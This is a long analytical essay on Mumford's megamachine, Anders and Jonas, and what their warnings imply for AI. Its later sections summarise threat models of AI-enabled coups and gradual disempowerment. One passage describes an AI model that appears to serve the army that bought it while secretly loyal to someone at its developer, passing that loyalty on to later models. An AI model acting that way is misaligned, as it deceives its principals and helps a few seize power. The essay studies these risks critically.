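# Mumford, Anders and Jonas on Technology Beyond Human Comprehension and Control, and What They Imply for AI

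## Who were Mumford, Anders and Jonas, and what did each call new?

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), Günther Anders (1902–1992) and Hans Jonas (1903–1993) were critics of technology who wrote their best-known work on the subject between the end of the Second World War and the early 1980s. Mumford was an American historian and critic of cities. Anders and Jonas were German-Jewish philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. All three held that technology had given people more power than they could understand or govern. They disagreed about how new this was. Mumford traced it back to Egypt in the age of the pyramids, Anders dated it to 1945, and Jonas attributed it to modern technology as a whole.

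Mumford grew up in New York and entered high school to prepare for engineering, but decided in 1912 to become a writer. According to the University at Albany's *About Lewis Mumford*, he attended City College, Columbia and the New School, choosing courses that interested him rather than those a degree required. He served in the navy in 1918 and 1919, and later wrote on architecture for *The New Yorker* for over thirty years. From 1938 he urged the United States to help other democracies against the totalitarian powers. His son Geddes died in combat in Italy in September 1944. *Technics and Civilization* (1934), his first big book on machines, was hopeful, but the two-volume *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970) was much less so. In it he described the megamachine, a centrally commanded organisation whose working parts are mostly people. The second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, was a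 main selection of the Book-of-the-Month Club, but many reviewers attacked it as too gloomy.

Anders, born Stern, came from Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. His father was the psychologist William Stern, known for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders took his doctorate at Freiburg under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, in 1924 according to Dries (2019), and also studied with Martin Heidegger. In 1929 he married Hannah Arendt, the future political theorist. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and three years later to the United States, where he worked for a time as an unskilled labourer in a Los Angeles factory. He settled in Vienna in 1950. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in two volumes, in 1956 and 1980, and he never published a planned third. He dedicated the first volume to his father, who had died in exile in North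 Carolina. Dawsey (2026) recounts in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders offered it as a defence of human dignity.

English readers waited a long time for a full translation of Anders's first volume. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, cites two essays, on broadcasting and the hydrogen bomb, that the magazine *Dissent* printed in 1956. In 2014, a UC Santa Barbara web page announced a translation of the part on radio and television. *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (Progressive Geographies, 2025) gave December 2025 as the publication date of the first full English version, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Dawsey attributes the recent interest in Anders partly to worries about AI and automation, along with climate change and the return of authoritarian politics.

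Jonas came from Mönchengladbach in the Rhineland. He enrolled at Freiburg in 1921, where he too studied under Husserl and Heidegger, and followed Heidegger to Marburg in 1923, according to The New School's *Hans Jonas*. He left Germany in 1933, and the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Biographie* dates his move to Jerusalem to 1935. He volunteered for the British army, served with an anti-aircraft battery at Haifa and joined the Jewish Brigade in 1944. When he returned to Germany in 1945, he learned that the Nazis had deported his mother to Łódź and murdered her in Auschwitz. Wiese (2005), in *Jonas, Hans*, connects this discovery with the passion of his later attempts to justify the value of life. He moved to Canada in 1949 and to the New School in New York in 1955.

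Jonas first became known for his studies of Gnosticism, a group of religious movements of late antiquity that, as he read them, regarded the material world as evil or alien. He came to think that modern existentialism, including Heidegger's, shared this contempt for the world, and he answered it first with a philosophy of living things and then with an ethics. He published the ethics, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, in 1979, when he was in his mid-seventies, and translated it with David Herr as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984. The imperative is that the effects of our actions must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Jonas received the Peace Prize of the German book trade in 1987 (Dries, 2023, *Primadonnendämmerung*).

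### What the bomb and the computer changed

Blake writes in *Lewis Mumford* (1991) that in the 1920s and 1930s Mumford expected social science and the newer industrial techniques to serve a more cooperative way of life. Hiroshima helped to end that hope, and by the late 1940s he thought that confidence in industry and large institutions was itself the chief obstacle to such a life. His article "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!" appeared in March 1946, seven months after the bombing, and the next year he began to campaign against the atomic bomb. He appeared in *The New York Times* on the same subject in March 1954, four weeks after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini.

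Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, quotes a letter to the British planner Frederic Osborn in which Mumford admitted that computers made the megamachine more frightening than he had supposed in his most pessimistic moments. Mumford (1964) had given the reason a few years earlier, in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*. The old systems of command had always depended on people, who sometimes disobeyed, and he argued that automation and "cybernetic direction" had removed this weakness.

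Anders treated 1945 as the start of a new age. Earlier weapons could kill many people, but after Hiroshima, he wrote, "humanity can be killed as a whole". The hydrogen bomb was his main example of what he called the Promethean gap: people's imagination, feeling and responsibility lag behind what they can make and do. He closely connected the Nazi death camps with the bomb. Computers were less central to his 1956 book than bombs and television, but Anna-Verena Nosthoff and Felix Maschewski describe him as a critic of cybernetics, the science of automatic control, from its beginnings. Their article appears in the journal issue introduced by *Utopia Inverted* (Müller and Mellor, 2019).

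The bomb is less central in Jonas's work, though his later book does discuss it. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to scholars of religion in Los Angeles, Jonas (1972) said that people's idea of their own power had changed when they discovered the damage to nature that led to the science of ecology. This choice of example affects his whole theory, because a nuclear war needs somebody to start it, whereas the harm Jonas had in mind builds up from ordinary acts with modest aims. Among inventions that act on people themselves, the lecture discussed longer life, the control of behaviour by drugs or implanted electrodes, and genetic design, but not computers.

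### Did Jonas take the argument from Anders?

Anders and Jonas met in Husserl's seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s and stayed friends for life. Grelz argues from their correspondence, held in the Jonas archive at Konstanz, that they exchanged ideas as well as friendship. Before his *Philosophical Essays* came out in 1974, Jonas wrote to Anders to apologise for having come too close to his arguments. Anders, who was a year older, replied kindly that there was plenty left to say about technology and responsibility, and that having read the book he was as proud of Jonas as a son is of his father. In the book, Jonas recommends a "healthy fear of our own 'Promethean' power", and Anders had used the figure of Prometheus since the 1940s. Archivportal-D's *Prinzip Verantwortung. Letters*, a catalogue entry for the letters Jonas kept about his 1979 book, also names Anders.

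This is good evidence that Jonas knew what Anders had written and saw the likeness, but weaker evidence that he got the idea there. The 1974 passages that Grelz finds closest to Anders include one that Jonas had already delivered in Los Angeles in 1972. Both men had also studied under Husserl and Heidegger and been exiled by the same regime, so they might well have arrived at similar thoughts separately. Their conclusions differ too. Anders asked each person to refuse to own things whose built-in purposes they could not adopt, while Jonas addressed his rule to public policy and said private conduct was too small in scale for it to apply. Anders probably had some influence on Jonas, but its extent is unknown, so readers can't assume that the two reached their similar views independently.

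### Three claims in one warning

Warnings like theirs usually combine three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The *novelty claim* is that a technology gives people or machines a power that has never existed before, which is a question for historians. The *loss-of-control claim* is that people cannot understand or direct a technology well enough to govern it. Experiments can help test this, as can the record of how institutions have coped. The *catastrophe forecast* is that a technology will, or probably will, cause a disaster affecting all of humanity.

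A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, Mumford complained in 1964 that too many cars were destroying cities. This is a fair example of a technology that nobody controlled, but no one has thought that cars would end the species.

| | Novelty claim | Loss-of-control claim | Catastrophe forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumford | Mostly no: an old pattern, on a new scale and now automated | Yes | Conditional: a warning of what may happen |
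| Anders | Yes, from 1945 | Yes | Closest to a real forecast |
| Jonas | Yes, for modern technology as a whole | Yes: foresight lags behind power | No: a possibility, with no probability attached |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Mumford wrote that life would not survive outside the "mechanical collective" once the system had consolidated its power, but a few lines later he insisted that his essay was "not a prediction of what will happen". His claim depended on that consolidation, and he thought people could still change course. He ended *The Pentagon of Power* by telling readers that the prison gates would open as soon as they chose to walk out. Jonas said only that the perishing of the whole through human action had become "a real possibility". Anders went further than either. In an essay published in instalments from 1989 to 1991, he was still asking what language could make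 people grasp the man-made apocalypse he saw looming.

The three differ on what is new, and Jonas made the most careful case for novelty. He started from the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, man ploughs the earth year after year and nets the creatures of the sea, but the earth is unwearied and the sea, in Jonas's gloss, inexhaustible. While people could believe that, nature needed no protection from them, and ethics could confine itself to dealings between neighbours who were alive at the same time. Jonas argued that all earlier moral systems therefore assumed that the human condition was fixed, that what was good for people was easy to tell, and that nobody's actions reached very far. Modern technology upsets these assumptions. Its effects spread over the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone, so later people must act in conditions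 that those who began the process never faced. Medicine was also preparing to alter the human condition itself.

Jonas's claim about "all" earlier ethics is too broad to rest on a chorus, a handful of maxims and some pages of Kant and Aristotle. The ancients also knew that land could suffer lasting damage, since Plato's *Critias* describes the hills of Attica as stripped of their soil. Jonas's claim still holds for the scale of the damage, which can now reach the whole biosphere instead of one coast, and that is a substantial difference.

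Jonas thought modern technology broke with the past, but Mumford thought it repeated an ancient pattern. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) placed the first megamachine in Egypt and Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, together with divine kingship, writing and organised conquest. He called the inventors of bombs, rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age" and thought they had the same illusions of unlimited power. He allowed that something had changed, because modern governments commanded energies that no pharaoh had, while conquerors like Genghis Khan had worked "under normal human limits". But he considered the compulsion behind it all older than the wheel.

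### Old warnings as evidence

Whether we can learn anything about the risk from the past depends on who is right in this disagreement. A *reference class* is the set of past cases we compare a new case with to estimate its probability, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in that set. Suppose a smoke alarm has gone off forty times, thirty-nine times because of toast and once because of a fire. The base rate of fire is one in forty, so a tenant who hears the alarm at breakfast can reasonably take her time checking. If it goes off at three in the morning with nobody in the kitchen, those forty alarms are the wrong reference class. The ones that went off at night are a better class, but there may be too few of them to give a useful base rate.

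If Mumford was right, we can study earlier megamachines and how they failed. He noted that a missing link in the chain of command was enough to make them fall apart. Jonas denied that such precedents exist. He wrote that technology moves only through unprecedented situations, for which "the lessons of experience are powerless". That is an overstatement, since by his own account people learned how vulnerable nature was from damage already done.

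One can also ask how often such warnings came true. A 1970 review of *The Pentagon of Power* in The New York Review of Books remarked on the wide choice of books then predicting disaster, from overpopulation and pollution to nuclear war and a relapse into barbarism, and added that all these disasters were unfortunately far from implausible.

The catastrophe that Anders feared has not happened in seventy years, which is some reason to doubt warnings about AI if they are like those of Mumford, Anders and Jonas. But the same record may be a reason to take the AI warnings seriously if the earlier claims about loss of control have turned out to be right, or if AI differs from the bomb in important ways.

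## What is the megamachine, and where does the computer fit?

Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. His 1966 essay *The First Megamachine* borrows a definition from the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, in which a machine is a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and do work. The parts need not be metal, so a gang of men dragging a block up a ramp qualifies if each man keeps to his own task and acts on command. Mumford thought archaeologists had missed this kind of machine because it consisted entirely of people and existed only while they obeyed.

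In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) argued that the king could not have commanded so many workers by armed force alone. He also needed their cooperation, or at least their "awed submission". Egyptians regarded the pharaoh as a god and his health as the health of the country, so his orders had an authority that no hunting chief could have claimed. The priests supported that authority with their knowledge. They kept the calendar, watched the stars and read omens. They hid their methods because outsiders who could check the predictions would have noticed the mistakes. Mumford quoted Ipu-wer, an Egyptian who complained after the fall of the Old Kingdom that the secrets of the temple "lay unbared", meaning that they had become public.

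The king's commands also had to reach the people who did the work. Scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses passed them down, and a good official changed nothing on the way. Writing helped because a written order made it possible to find out who had failed to carry it out. The same officials collected the taxes and rounded up the labourers, and the army forced people to comply. Mumford suspected that the army was older than the labour gangs, and he thought kings used much the same methods to build cities as to destroy them.

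The whole machine "went dead" once royal power failed. If people stopped believing in the king, his officials could only make requests, and without officials his orders could not reach beyond the palace.

### The Great Pyramid in horsepower

Mumford's main example was the Great Pyramid at Giza, the tomb of the pharaoh Khufu. It is 755 feet along each side and was originally 481 feet high. The sides differ in length by less than eight inches, or under 0.1 per cent, and the slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. Mumford says the Egyptians built it with ramps, levers and sledges, but without the wheel or the pulley. He put the workforce at 100,000 men and their combined power at about 10,000 horsepower.

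That gives each man a tenth of a horsepower, or about 75 watts, a reasonable output for someone working all day. The total is roughly 7.5 megawatts, about what one large wind turbine produces in a good wind. Mumford also estimated that four or five million people lived in the Nile valley, so by his figures building the pyramid occupied at least one Egyptian in fifty, counting children and the old.

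The figure of 100,000 is doubtful. It comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote in about 450 BC, some two thousand years after the pyramid was built, as the archaeologist Mark Lehner points out in PBS's *Excavating the Lost City*. Egyptologists now often suggest something nearer 20,000, which at Mumford's rate would come to 2,000 horsepower. Live Science's *Giza Secret Revealed* gives about 10,000 for the builders of a later pyramid, Menkaure's, but that pyramid has only about a tenth of the volume of Khufu's, so its estimate is weak evidence for the size of Khufu's workforce. A smaller workforce doesn't weaken Mumford's thesis, because finishing the same pyramid with a fifth as many men would have taken even better organisation than he thought.

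In 1964 Mumford wrote that the early authoritarian systems rested on "ruthless physical coercion, forced labor and slavery". Two years later he described the pyramid builders more carefully, as skilled craftsmen with an army of labourers whom the crown drafted from the farms every quarter. The second account has held up better. AERA's *The Lost City of the Pyramids* describes a town south of the Sphinx that excavators began to uncover in 1988. The crown had planned the town for the builders, and labourers, craftsmen, managers and administrators lived there. Betz, in *Who Built the Egyptian Pyramids?*, cites the workers' tombs as evidence that the workers were local, received pay and ate extremely well.

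Written records are consistent with this. *This ancient diary reveals how Egyptians built the Great Pyramid* (Parra, 2024) describes papyri from Wadi al-Jarf on the Red Sea coast, including the logbook of an official named Merer. They record deliveries of stone to Giza. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 the Egyptian archaeologist Zahi Hawass released details of red-ochre inscriptions above the King's Chamber that list rotating work gangs and the number of days they worked.

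The builders may still have been forced to work, since a conscript can draw pay and eat beef, and a farmer whose district owed the king a season's labour may have had no way to refuse. But the evidence does count against Mumford's picture of the workers as "interchangeable" parts who gave up all initiative. According to *Neighborhood to National Network*, the layout of the settlement suggests that the authorities raised labour through existing ties between people from the same village, neighbourhood or district. Mumford knew that gangs had painted names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks, and he joked that these men would have felt at home on an assembly line. At Menkaure's pyramid, two rival gangs called themselves the Friends of Menkaure and the Drunkards of Menkaure, names that seem to express loyalty to a team.

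Yet the same graffiti support what Mumford wrote about administration. Egyptologists infer from them that a gang of about a thousand men was made up of five groups of two hundred, each with ten teams of twenty, which closely matches the chain of command he described. But the archaeology also suggests that village loyalty accounted for some of what he attributed to awe and fear.

Mumford's account of the collapse also needs correcting. He wrote that a shattering revolt came "soon after" the Great Pyramids, but the Old Kingdom lasted more than three centuries after Khufu. Egypt therefore gives us little reason to expect megamachines to fall apart quickly.

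### From the pharaoh to the president

Harrington (1968), reviewing the first volume, complained that the theory "either asserts too little or too much". If Mumford meant only that complex work needs a division of labour and a hierarchy, every economic historian already knew that. If he meant that building rockets was the "exact modern equivalent" of building pyramids, he was ignoring the main difference between them, which is that rockets, unlike pyramids, gave the American government an excuse to subsidise a revolutionary technology. Harrington nevertheless shared many of Mumford's conclusions.

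His objection works against Mumford's grander sentences, but Mumford also made a more modest claim, that absolute command, secret expertise, obedient administration and armed force tend to occur together and strengthen one another. This distinguishes his idea from simple division of labour, which a pin factory has without any priests or soldiers. Historians can check whether he was right, and the project that built the atomic bomb fits his claim well. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) cast the wartime president as the king and a secret enclave of scientists as the priesthood, alongside an enlarged bureaucracy, the armed forces and industry. Secrecy was so tight that Harry Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president.

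Mumford argued that the arrangement lasted beyond the war because the threat of another war sustained it. The Cold War cost the United States over fifty billion dollars a year, and the money tied universities and companies to military plans. He called reactors, rockets, motorways and underground control centres the new pyramids, and nuclear shelters the new tombs. Some of his evidence was careless. He wrote that the thirty-five billion dollars spent on atomic energy over twenty years exceeded all American military spending on the Second World War, which was about three hundred billion.

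Mumford was also too sure that secrecy would win. Licsko (1993) quotes his argument that the Soviet and American megamachines had traded characteristics. In his account, the Russians relied more on science, while the Americans built up secret agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which no legislature had "effectively challenged". Five years after Mumford published this, a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed assassination plots and illegal spying on Americans. Congress then set up permanent committees to watch the agencies, and in 1978 it required warrants for many wiretaps. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans anyway. The political controls were weaker than reformers had hoped, but the pharaohs' subjects had no comparable way to check their rulers.

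### The bribe

The modern megamachine secures obedience mostly through rewards, rather than through punishment as the pharaohs did. In his 1964 essay Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities once available only to a small minority. In return, people must ask for nothing the system does not provide and take everything it does, in the amounts it requires. Mumford insisted that the goods were real. In 1970 he listed refrigerators, cars, telephones, washing machines and the computer among them. Loeb notes in Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* that Mumford himself rode in cars and talked to his friends on the telephone.

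For most of the world, however, these goods were not a bribe. The New York Review of Books pointed out that no preindustrial society had abolished famine or acute poverty on a large scale, and cited the famines that stretched from India to Spain between 1867 and 1870. It doubted that many Indians or Indonesians would worry about overproduction in the foreseeable future. A family that has just stopped going hungry has good reason to take the bargain, and Mumford never clearly says what he would offer instead.

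It also matters what people commit to when they accept the goods. Someone who buys a washing machine can choose among several makers, use it when she likes and go back to the sink if it breaks, and the manufacturer learns nothing about her. She seems to have given up no freedom. But if she leaves a social network, she will lose touch with people. In Loeb's account, the bribe attracts people to a new platform with its benefits, and once their friends and customers are there, the fear of missing out keeps them from leaving. He calls this later stage "megatechnic blackmail". He cites the media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer, who studied people who refuse to use Facebook and found that refusal was a privilege, open mainly to people who could manage without the site.

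Loeb's version is better than Mumford's because Loeb explains which goods trap people. The more a product's value depends on everyone else using it, the more people lose by refusing it.

### The computer on the throne

Mumford gave the computer the highest position in the modern megamachine. In 1970 he wrote of a "Central Computer" that would replace the divine king as the final decision maker. In a passage Licsko quotes from a later book, he listed the king's successors as the director, the chief of staff, the party secretary, the president, and "tomorrow the Omnicomputer".

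Mumford feared the computer even though he did not think computers were very clever. Loeb recounts that he called some of the enthusiasm for them overrated and mentioned the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing. He believed that a computer could carry out a program but never invent a new one. He was wrong about that, since AI systems now write new programs every day. Whether they could also take over the work of the megamachine's human parts is a separate question. But his fear did not depend on how clever the machine was, because he expected people to hand over their decisions to it. He wrote that the safe use of computers depended on whether their employers could "keep their own heads" and reserve the final decision for themselves.

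Mumford also expected the computer to watch people. He called it the eye of the sun god and predicted that eventually "no action, no conversation" would escape it. Loeb connects this remarkable 1970 forecast with Google, Facebook and the NSA, and a modern phone does record where its owner goes, what she looks up and whom she writes to. Mumford also thought that all disobedience would be punished, but punishment has spread much less than surveillance. In most democracies, companies use these records mainly to sell advertising, and people have lost a great deal of privacy but much less autonomy.

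### Did computing become more centralised?

Mumford's 1964 essay offers a better test for computers than his later books do. It distinguishes two kinds of technology that had coexisted since late Neolithic times. *Authoritarian technics* are large, powerful systems that a centre directs, and they are unstable. *Democratic technics* are small in scale and rely mainly on human skill. Even when they include machines, they stay "under the active direction of the craftsman or the farmer". They achieve less but spread widely and recover easily from damage. His examples were the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of Athens, which no royal order had shaped. For any computer, then, the test is who directs it and whether it still works when the centre fails or cuts it off.

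When Mumford was writing, the evidence about computers supported him. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The military funded much of the research, including the Perceptron, an early neural network, and the Arpanet, which grew into the internet. Hong attributes Mumford's loss of optimism partly to the new sciences of information and control. A typical mainframe of the time filled a room and belonged to a large organisation or to IBM, which leased it out. Most users never touched the machine, but handed in their work on punched cards and came back later for the results.

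Then computers became cheap. The Apple II went on sale in 1977 and IBM's personal computer in 1981. An accountant could buy one and write her own programs, and no one elsewhere could see what she was doing or switch the machine off. By Mumford's 1964 standards, this was democratic technics. The internet was a more mixed case. The military had paid for its ancestor, but it had no central computer, and in the 1990s anyone with a modest computer could run a website on it.

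Loeb doubts that any of this would have changed Mumford's mind. He thinks Mumford would have seen the personal computer as another bribe, a gadget that seemed democratic but brought people into an authoritarian system. On this reading, a smartphone makes its user more dependent on the megamachine, whether that user is a president or an activist.

If mainframes confirm the theory because they are centralised, and personal computers confirm it because they only look decentralised, then nothing engineers build could count against it. The theory is even harder to refute because Mumford said he was giving a warning, not a prediction. Loeb nearly concedes this when he writes that people's verdict on Mumford's forecasts probably depends as much on whether they share Mumford's outlook as on anything in particular that he wrote. Later machines give Loeb a better defence, since a phone that sends its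 owner's data to a company does help a central system grow, as he says. But the accountant's computer of 1981 sent nothing to anybody. The theory was wrong about it, and is more useful if its defenders admit this.

Since then much of computing has moved back to the centre. Companies began to keep people's files, messages and programs in large data centres, and AI has taken this further. Training one of the most capable models takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own many of the largest data centres. Most people use such a model by sending a request to a machine they never see, much as an engineer in 1964 handed in punched cards. The company can change the model overnight or close the account, and the user has no working copy to fall back on.

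This looks more like Mumford's forecast than anything in the 1980s did, but it differs in important ways. Mumford's Omnicomputer was to be a single thing, whereas these companies compete and operate under rival governments. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run those models privately. Owning a system is also different from directing what people do with it. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T owned nearly all the telephones in American homes, but it didn't decide what people said on them. An AI company has more influence than AT&T had, because its model writes half of the conversation.

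The movement from mainframes to personal computers and back is also hard to explain by a myth. People admired machines throughout, but the price of chips changed, and so did how much a company could gain by putting many of them in one place. This supports the complaint The New York Review of Books made in 1970 that Mumford blamed the pride of scientists for what an economy of "unlimited accumulation" had done. It argued that even humbler and more responsible scientists could not have prevented the crisis by themselves.

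A related complaint is that Mumford neglected class and conflict. This is unfair to his account of Egypt, where he wrote that the megamachine had divided workers from those who lived in idleness on what the workers produced, but fairer to his account of the present. In 1964 he said that the modern system had no visible ruler and that even its technical and managerial elite were trapped in it. The owner of a data centre may feel trapped by his competitors, but he is not trapped in the same way as a clerk whose job his software has taken, and the two want different things from the government. Loeb partly corrects this by treating Google, Facebook and Amazon as parts of a wider megamachine and the people who head them as its royalty. Unlike the system Mumford described, this one has identifiable leaders, and shareholders, courts and voters can sometimes overrule them.

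## Can AI replace the megamachine's human parts?

A machine made of people stops when enough of them refuse to work. In March 1920 a brigade of mutinous soldiers marched into Berlin, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. The elected ministers fled. Kapp had the soldiers, but he gave up after four days because workers stopped the city's trains and cut off its gas and electricity, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money.

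Mumford thought that automation had removed a defence against the megamachine, which was that its human parts could refuse orders. In his 1964 essay, he called the people in the old systems of command "servomechanisms", an engineering term for devices that turn a control signal into movement, but wrote that they were "still human enough to harbor purposes" of their own. In a passage of *The Pentagon of Power* that Loeb quotes, he described a new megamachine that would "completely neutralize or eliminate its once human parts". He contrasted Aztec priests, who killed their victims by hand, one at a time, and had to threaten onlookers who turned away in disgust, with the men in the control centres of the Pentagon and the Kremlin. These men could kill far more people "merely by pressing a button", with no need for threats and few people in a position to refuse.

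He also had a theory of how people become replaceable. In the book's chapter on automation, excerpted in the blog post *Another Mumford Reading Excerpt, The Pentagon of Power* (2012), Mumford credited the surge of industrial energy after 1750 to organisation rather than to the steam engine. Factories copied the discipline of armies, monasteries and government offices. Scientists likewise divided knowledge into short, standard papers long before any machine could process them. Many offices have since divided and standardised their own work. An AI model could learn a benefits clerk's job largely from the files if the clerk follows a written procedure, fills in fixed fields and passes the case on.

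But Mumford announced the victory of automation too early. After his 1964 essay, the United States drafted well over a million men during the Vietnam War, and in June 1971 the retired Marine colonel Robert Heinl reported that units there were refusing combat and that the army was close to collapse. When the automatic controls of John Glenn's spacecraft malfunctioned in 1962, Glenn flew it by hand. Mumford liked to tell this story as a reason to put people back in charge, but it also shows that the automation of the time still depended on them.

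CounterPunch's *Homo Technomorphis* (2014) sums up Mumford's remedy as "resistance, refusal, withdrawal", and Hong describes it as the advice to be a Thoreau rather than a Marx. Withdrawal hurts the megamachine only if it needs the people who withdraw. The "magnificent bribe" also depends on this need, since a ruler has no reason to buy the loyalty of people he can do without. Mumford's advice made sense in the America of 1970 only because he was wrong about automation and the country still needed its workers and soldiers. If AI makes him right by replacing them, the advice will stop working.

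### A plot and a drift

Two arguments from 2025 hold that AI could replace the megamachine's human parts. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made one that April in *AI-enabled coups*. They start from the premise that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many helpers, who might refuse. They argue that AI will be able to do the helpers' work, that leaders could make it loyal to themselves, and that a small group might have sole access to the best systems. If all four premises hold, a president, a general or the head of an AI company could take over even an established democracy. The AI's loyalty could also be secret. A model might appear to serve the army that bought it while working for someone at the company that trained it, and it could pass that loyalty on to later models it helped to build.

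*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the other argument, which involves no plotters. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, for example, because they pay its taxes and serve in its army. Once AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states that keep people on will lose to those that don't. Each decision to replace someone may be lawful and sensible, and the AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask.

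Kulveit and colleagues add two premises to explain why nobody would stop this. First, where a market or a state already rewards harmful conduct, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do. Second, trouble in one system would spread to the others, because a company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the state without its depending on them in return. They might stay rich but lose their influence or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems use both more profitably.

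Both scenarios depend on AI replacing people on a large scale. The one Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe also requires somebody who wants to rule and a machine that obeys him, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe requires competition to continue for years without people successfully resisting it. A safeguard against one scenario may therefore do nothing to prevent the other.

### How much has refusal restrained rulers?

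Rulers need cooperation, but the protection this gives is easy to exaggerate. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him, found other commanders and cleared Tiananmen Square. A refusal works only if the ruler can't find a substitute in time. This usually requires many people to refuse at once, and each of them must expect the others to refuse too.

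Soldiers can also refuse orders they should obey. When Kapp's men approached Berlin, the defence minister wanted the regular army to stop them, but General Hans von Seeckt would not let German troops fire on other German troops. His refusal helped the coup, which ended because workers and civil servants refused to cooperate with it. Anyone who wants to preserve human discretion in armies has to accept harmful refusals as well as helpful ones.

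Kulveit and colleagues claim that states treat people well because they need them. Part of their evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments can buy the support of the army and the rich, and ordinary citizens have little to bargain with. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia fit this description, but Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, with courts, parties and unions that could decide what to do with the money. This suggests that when a state stops needing its citizens, the danger is greatest where they already have little power.

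Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, but politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that humans still count the votes, enforce the law and staff the army, and that nobody has seen what happens to elections when they don't. That reply is fair, but it makes the premise impossible to check against the past.

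Rulers who depend on their people don't always treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argued in a 2022 article on the origins of public schools that governments often expanded them after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience. Most rulers who needed people have both invested in them and indoctrinated them to some degree.

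### Engineers, officials and soldiers

The best figures on how much work AI can take over come from software engineering. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Google DeepMind said the same month that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These figures are compatible, because a change that an engineer directs and a model writes counts as AI-written by Anthropic's measure and as human-steered by DeepMind's. Anthropic's engineers, too, increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Both companies would therefore still suffer great damage if everyone walked out.

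A leader could, however, get round a walkout by *most* of them if enough people stayed, and AI reduces the number needed. Anthropic also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Taken literally, this means 22 engineers could now produce as much code as a thousand did then. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, so the number of engineers needed is surely higher.

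AI engineers have already used this power once. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. The staff used their power to restore a leader rather than restrain one, but the board gave in because the company was worth little without them. If AI could have done most of their work, the board could have let many of them leave.

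Officials may be easier to replace than engineers, since much of their work is reading files, applying rules and writing letters. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the people who apply the law also use their own judgement, so a harsh order often becomes milder as officials carry it out. For example, a clerk may lose the file or warn the family. Surveillance has also needed many people. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, not counting its informers. AI can already transcribe telephone calls and search messages with a tiny fraction of that staff.

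Still, the Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters of 1989, and that knowledge did not save the regime. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the authorities held back the armed police and soldiers they had assembled. They lacked the will to shoot, and better surveillance would not have given it to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will let governments break up protests before they grow, which might have prevented the march. But if surveillance fails to stop a protest early, a government still needs people or machines to use force in the street.

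Machines are furthest from replacing soldiers at holding territory and controlling people. Drones have done much of the killing in Ukraine since 2022, but crews launch them, repair them and supply their batteries, and infantry still hold the ground. A coup also requires people to guard ministries, arrest opponents and control crowds without destroying the city. Robots can't yet do this at scale. A government could try to rule by threatening to kill people from the air, but it would still need people to run hospitals and collect rubbish.

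So the premise that AI can do the helpers' work is close to true for much work on a screen and false for most physical work. If machines were making people unnecessary across the economy, labour's share of national income should fall steeply. It has not yet done so in America, where Kulveit and colleagues report that it has been about 60% for over a century.

### How soon would a strike hurt?

AI depends on many workers outside the companies that train it, but some have more power to stop it than others. Power-station and grid workers could stop a data centre within hours or days, depending on how much fuel it keeps for its generators. Chip workers would take much longer. If everyone at Taiwan's chip factories stopped work tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep running for years, though no company could expand much or replace worn-out parts. The people who connect new data centres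 to the grid can also delay growth.

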